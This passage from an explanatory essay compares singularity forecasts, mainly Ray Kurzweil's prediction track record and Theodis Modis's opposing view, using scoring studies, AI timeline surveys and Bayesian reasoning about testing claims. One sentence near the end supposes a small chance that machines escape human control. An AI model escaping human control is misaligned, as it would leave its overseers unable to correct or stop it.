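These results are of limited use for judging forecasts of a singularity. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely. Forecasters knew which countries had nuclear programmes and could compare them with earlier cases, but there has never been a technological singularity. The score also measures only how well people ranked the cases, so someone whose probabilities were all ten times too high could still get a perfect score.

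Technology forecasts have a more uneven record. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought likely by 2000. Richard Albright checked the list in 2002 and found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications had come true, but fewer than half of those in each other field. Open Philanthropy found his method reasonable enough that it did not repeat the work. Kurzweil's forecast covers medicine, manufacturing and human brains as well as computers.

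### Kurzweil's own record

Kurzweil's record is unusually useful because few forecasters have published as many dated predictions. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, scored 147 of those for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong.

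Independent readers were much less generous. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group rated the same list more harshly. Armstrong later organised a similar exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

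| Who scored the predictions | Year | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Much of the gap for 2009 comes from vague wording. Kurzweil predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He counts this as correct because people carried music players and phones in their pockets or wore them on their sleeves. Many readers would say a phone in a pocket is not embedded in clothing. He also counts some predictions as essentially correct if they were only a few years from coming true, arguing that he was forecasting decades, not exact years. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* calls scoring him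 "a difficult and contentious exercise" and cites an earlier list in which he counted 108 predictions, not 147.

The programmer Dan Luu scores Kurzweil even lower, at 7% accuracy, in *Futurist predictions*. *Linkpost Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* reports that he also argues that futurists have a bad record, and that this weakens current attempts to forecast problems decades ahead. Others who reviewed the record of past futurists found it respectable. Kurzweil's scores range from 7% to 86%, so a percentage means little unless the scorers have agreed on the rules.

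The scores also ignore how difficult each prediction was, because *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told the volunteers to disregard whether a prediction was trivial. The prediction they rated most accurate was that an underclass would still be an issue. They unanimously rejected five predictions, several of them about virtual reality so convincing that people would prefer it to meeting in person. Many of Kurzweil's predictions depend on the same trend in computing, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Armstrong thinks even a 30% success rate is much better than chance for such specific claims. That seems reasonable, but nobody has calculated what success rate chance would produce.

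Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate over twenty years than over ten, as would be expected if forecast errors grow with time. But the two lists of predictions cover different subjects, so the horizon may not explain the whole difference. Some predictions also came true at a different time or for a different reason than he forecast. For example, he predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote by 2019, which was false that year but became true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic.

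A delay would matter much more for Kurzweil's date than for his dispute with Modis. If everything took twice as long as Kurzweil expected in 2005, the singularity would come in about 2085, which is forty years later than he forecast, but Modis would also be wrong.

### When experts and crowds expect advanced AI

Group forecasts don't rely on one person, but they usually concern a different event. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, surveys experts and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers, and the website Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who takes part.

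| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a set of language, exam and video-game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI: a system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
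| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can fully take over every occupation | 2116 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that the event happens before 2100. Its panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. A typical expert on the panel therefore gives the event roughly a 40% chance of happening by 2050, half of 80%.

The forecast dates depend heavily on the definition. When AI Impacts asked the same researchers about every task in one question and every occupation in another, their dates differed by 69 years, although an occupation consists of tasks. The gap suggests that the answers reflect the wording as well as any considered view of the future. The survey also predates the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026.

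None of these forecasts is about Kurzweil's singularity, which he expects in 2045. The experts' median of 2047 is close to that date, but it refers to AI at roughly the level of skilled people, which Kurzweil expects by 2029. The experts expect such AI about two decades later than he does, while the Metaculus crowd is close to his date. He then expects another sixteen years of progress before machines far exceed people and transform human life. An AI system could meet every definition in the table without transforming human life in that way, particularly if physical work or regulation held back its use.

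Earlier forecasts of AI give little reason to put much trust in any median date. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another. Forecasters most often put AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were writing in. Kurzweil is an exception. He has said since 1999 that it will arrive in 2029, and a fixed date is much easier to prove wrong than one that keeps moving.

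### Why time tests the two claims differently

Even with agreed definitions, Kurzweil's claim and Modis's claim would face different tests.

| Claim | When events can refute it | When events can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A singularity by 2045 | From 2046 | Any day until the end of 2045 |
| No singularity this century | Any day until the end of 2100 | After 2100 |

Kurzweil's claim could be proved wrong within the lifetime of most people now alive. Modis's forecast could be proved wrong at any time, but it can't be confirmed for another 74 years. Each year without a singularity supports it slightly, as uneventful years do for any forecast that something will not happen.

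The failure of one claim would also only partly confirm the other. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a singularity by 2045, 30% to one between 2046 and 2100, and 20% to none this century. If 2045 passes without one, the chances of the last two possibilities rise in proportion, to 60% and 40%. This person's confidence in Modis's claim would double, but they would still think a singularity later in the century more likely.

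The word "about" weakens the test further. If machines transformed human life in 2049, Kurzweil could fairly say he had been almost right. The two sides would need to agree beforehand how late a singularity could come and still count, because afterwards each would have an interest in the answer.

### Testing both claims sooner

Intermediate predictions can provide evidence long before the final date. How much evidence depends on how differently the two sides expect things to turn out. The rule is

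new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if Kurzweil is right)/(probability if Modis is right).

Suppose Kurzweil's supporters give an 80% chance that world output will grow by more than 10% in some year before 2040, while Modis's supporters give it 2%. If this happens, the odds shift by a factor of 40 in Kurzweil's favour, and someone who began 50% confident in Kurzweil's view would become about 98% confident. If it does not happen, the odds shift by a factor of about 5 in Modis's favour, and that person's confidence in Kurzweil's view would fall to about 17%. Either result would be informative, but only because both sides had stated their probabilities in advance.

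Several of Kurzweil's predictions can be tested soon, including that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 and that brains will be linked to the cloud in the 2030s. He also predicts that 1,000 dollars will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second by the early 2030s, which is easy to check. Nvidia's H100 chip, at roughly 30,000 dollars, delivered about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second for each 1,000 dollars. If that figure doubled every sixteen months from 2022, it would reach 10¹⁷ in about 2038. This estimate is rough because other chips offer better value, but we will know within a decade whether this prediction was right.

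Modis has also made many near-term forecasts, and most of his S-curve forecasts have been wrong. These errors do not refute his main claim because he never said which forecasts it depended on. His expectation that demand for computing will run out would be a better test than his forecasts of Windows releases or road deaths, because Kurzweil's forecast depends on that demand.

Even the population forecast for 2700 has implications that people can check much earlier. Growing from 8.3 billion to 1.75 trillion by then requires an average of about 0.8% a year, which is the present rate. At that pace the world would have about 15 billion people in 2100. An S-curve's percentage growth is fastest at the start, so a single curve to that ceiling would require an even larger population in 2100. The UN projects about 10 billion. If the UN is right, the forecast could still be correct only if most of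 the growth came from new S-curves after 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute makes such comparisons through adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree about AI work together to find out why, including which nearer events would change their minds. Such events are hard to find. If a machine passed the Turing test in 2029, one of Kurzweil's forecasts would have come true, but a sceptic could accept that and still doubt that human life will be transformed by 2045.

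### Distant events can still be likely

Whether we can test a forecast has no bearing on how probable the event it predicts is. An event with a 1% chance each year has a 53% chance of happening within 75 years and a 95% chance within 300. The longer horizon makes the event more likely and the forecast harder to check. Modis therefore had good reason to confine his forecast to this century, but his choice is not evidence that a singularity is unlikely after 2100.

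An untestable forecast can still be important. Engineers design nuclear waste repositories to last many thousands of years. Nobody now alive will learn whether they do, but it would be irresponsible to ignore the distant future for that reason. Similarly, a small chance that machines will escape human control would matter even if no one could estimate it well. The importance of a forecast does not make it more accurate, but it does give people a reason to prepare for several outcomes instead of relying on one date.

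Some claims about the distant future do not depend on extending a trend. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the laws of motion have passed many tests and the orbits change very little. Physical limits on heat and computation rule out endless exponential growth on Earth, and no share of a population can exceed 100%. We can test the physical laws behind such claims today, even when the claims concern the distant future.

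Such limits rule out some outcomes, but they rarely let us predict which of the others will happen. Kurzweil accepts that computing has physical limits, and calculated in 2010 that it would reach them late in this century, after human intelligence had expanded trillions-fold. Limits that distant would not prevent a singularity in 2045. No physical limit supports Modis's assurance that superhuman machines will pose no threat even by 2700, which depends on how much computing people will want and how much power they will give to machines. Both could change within decades.
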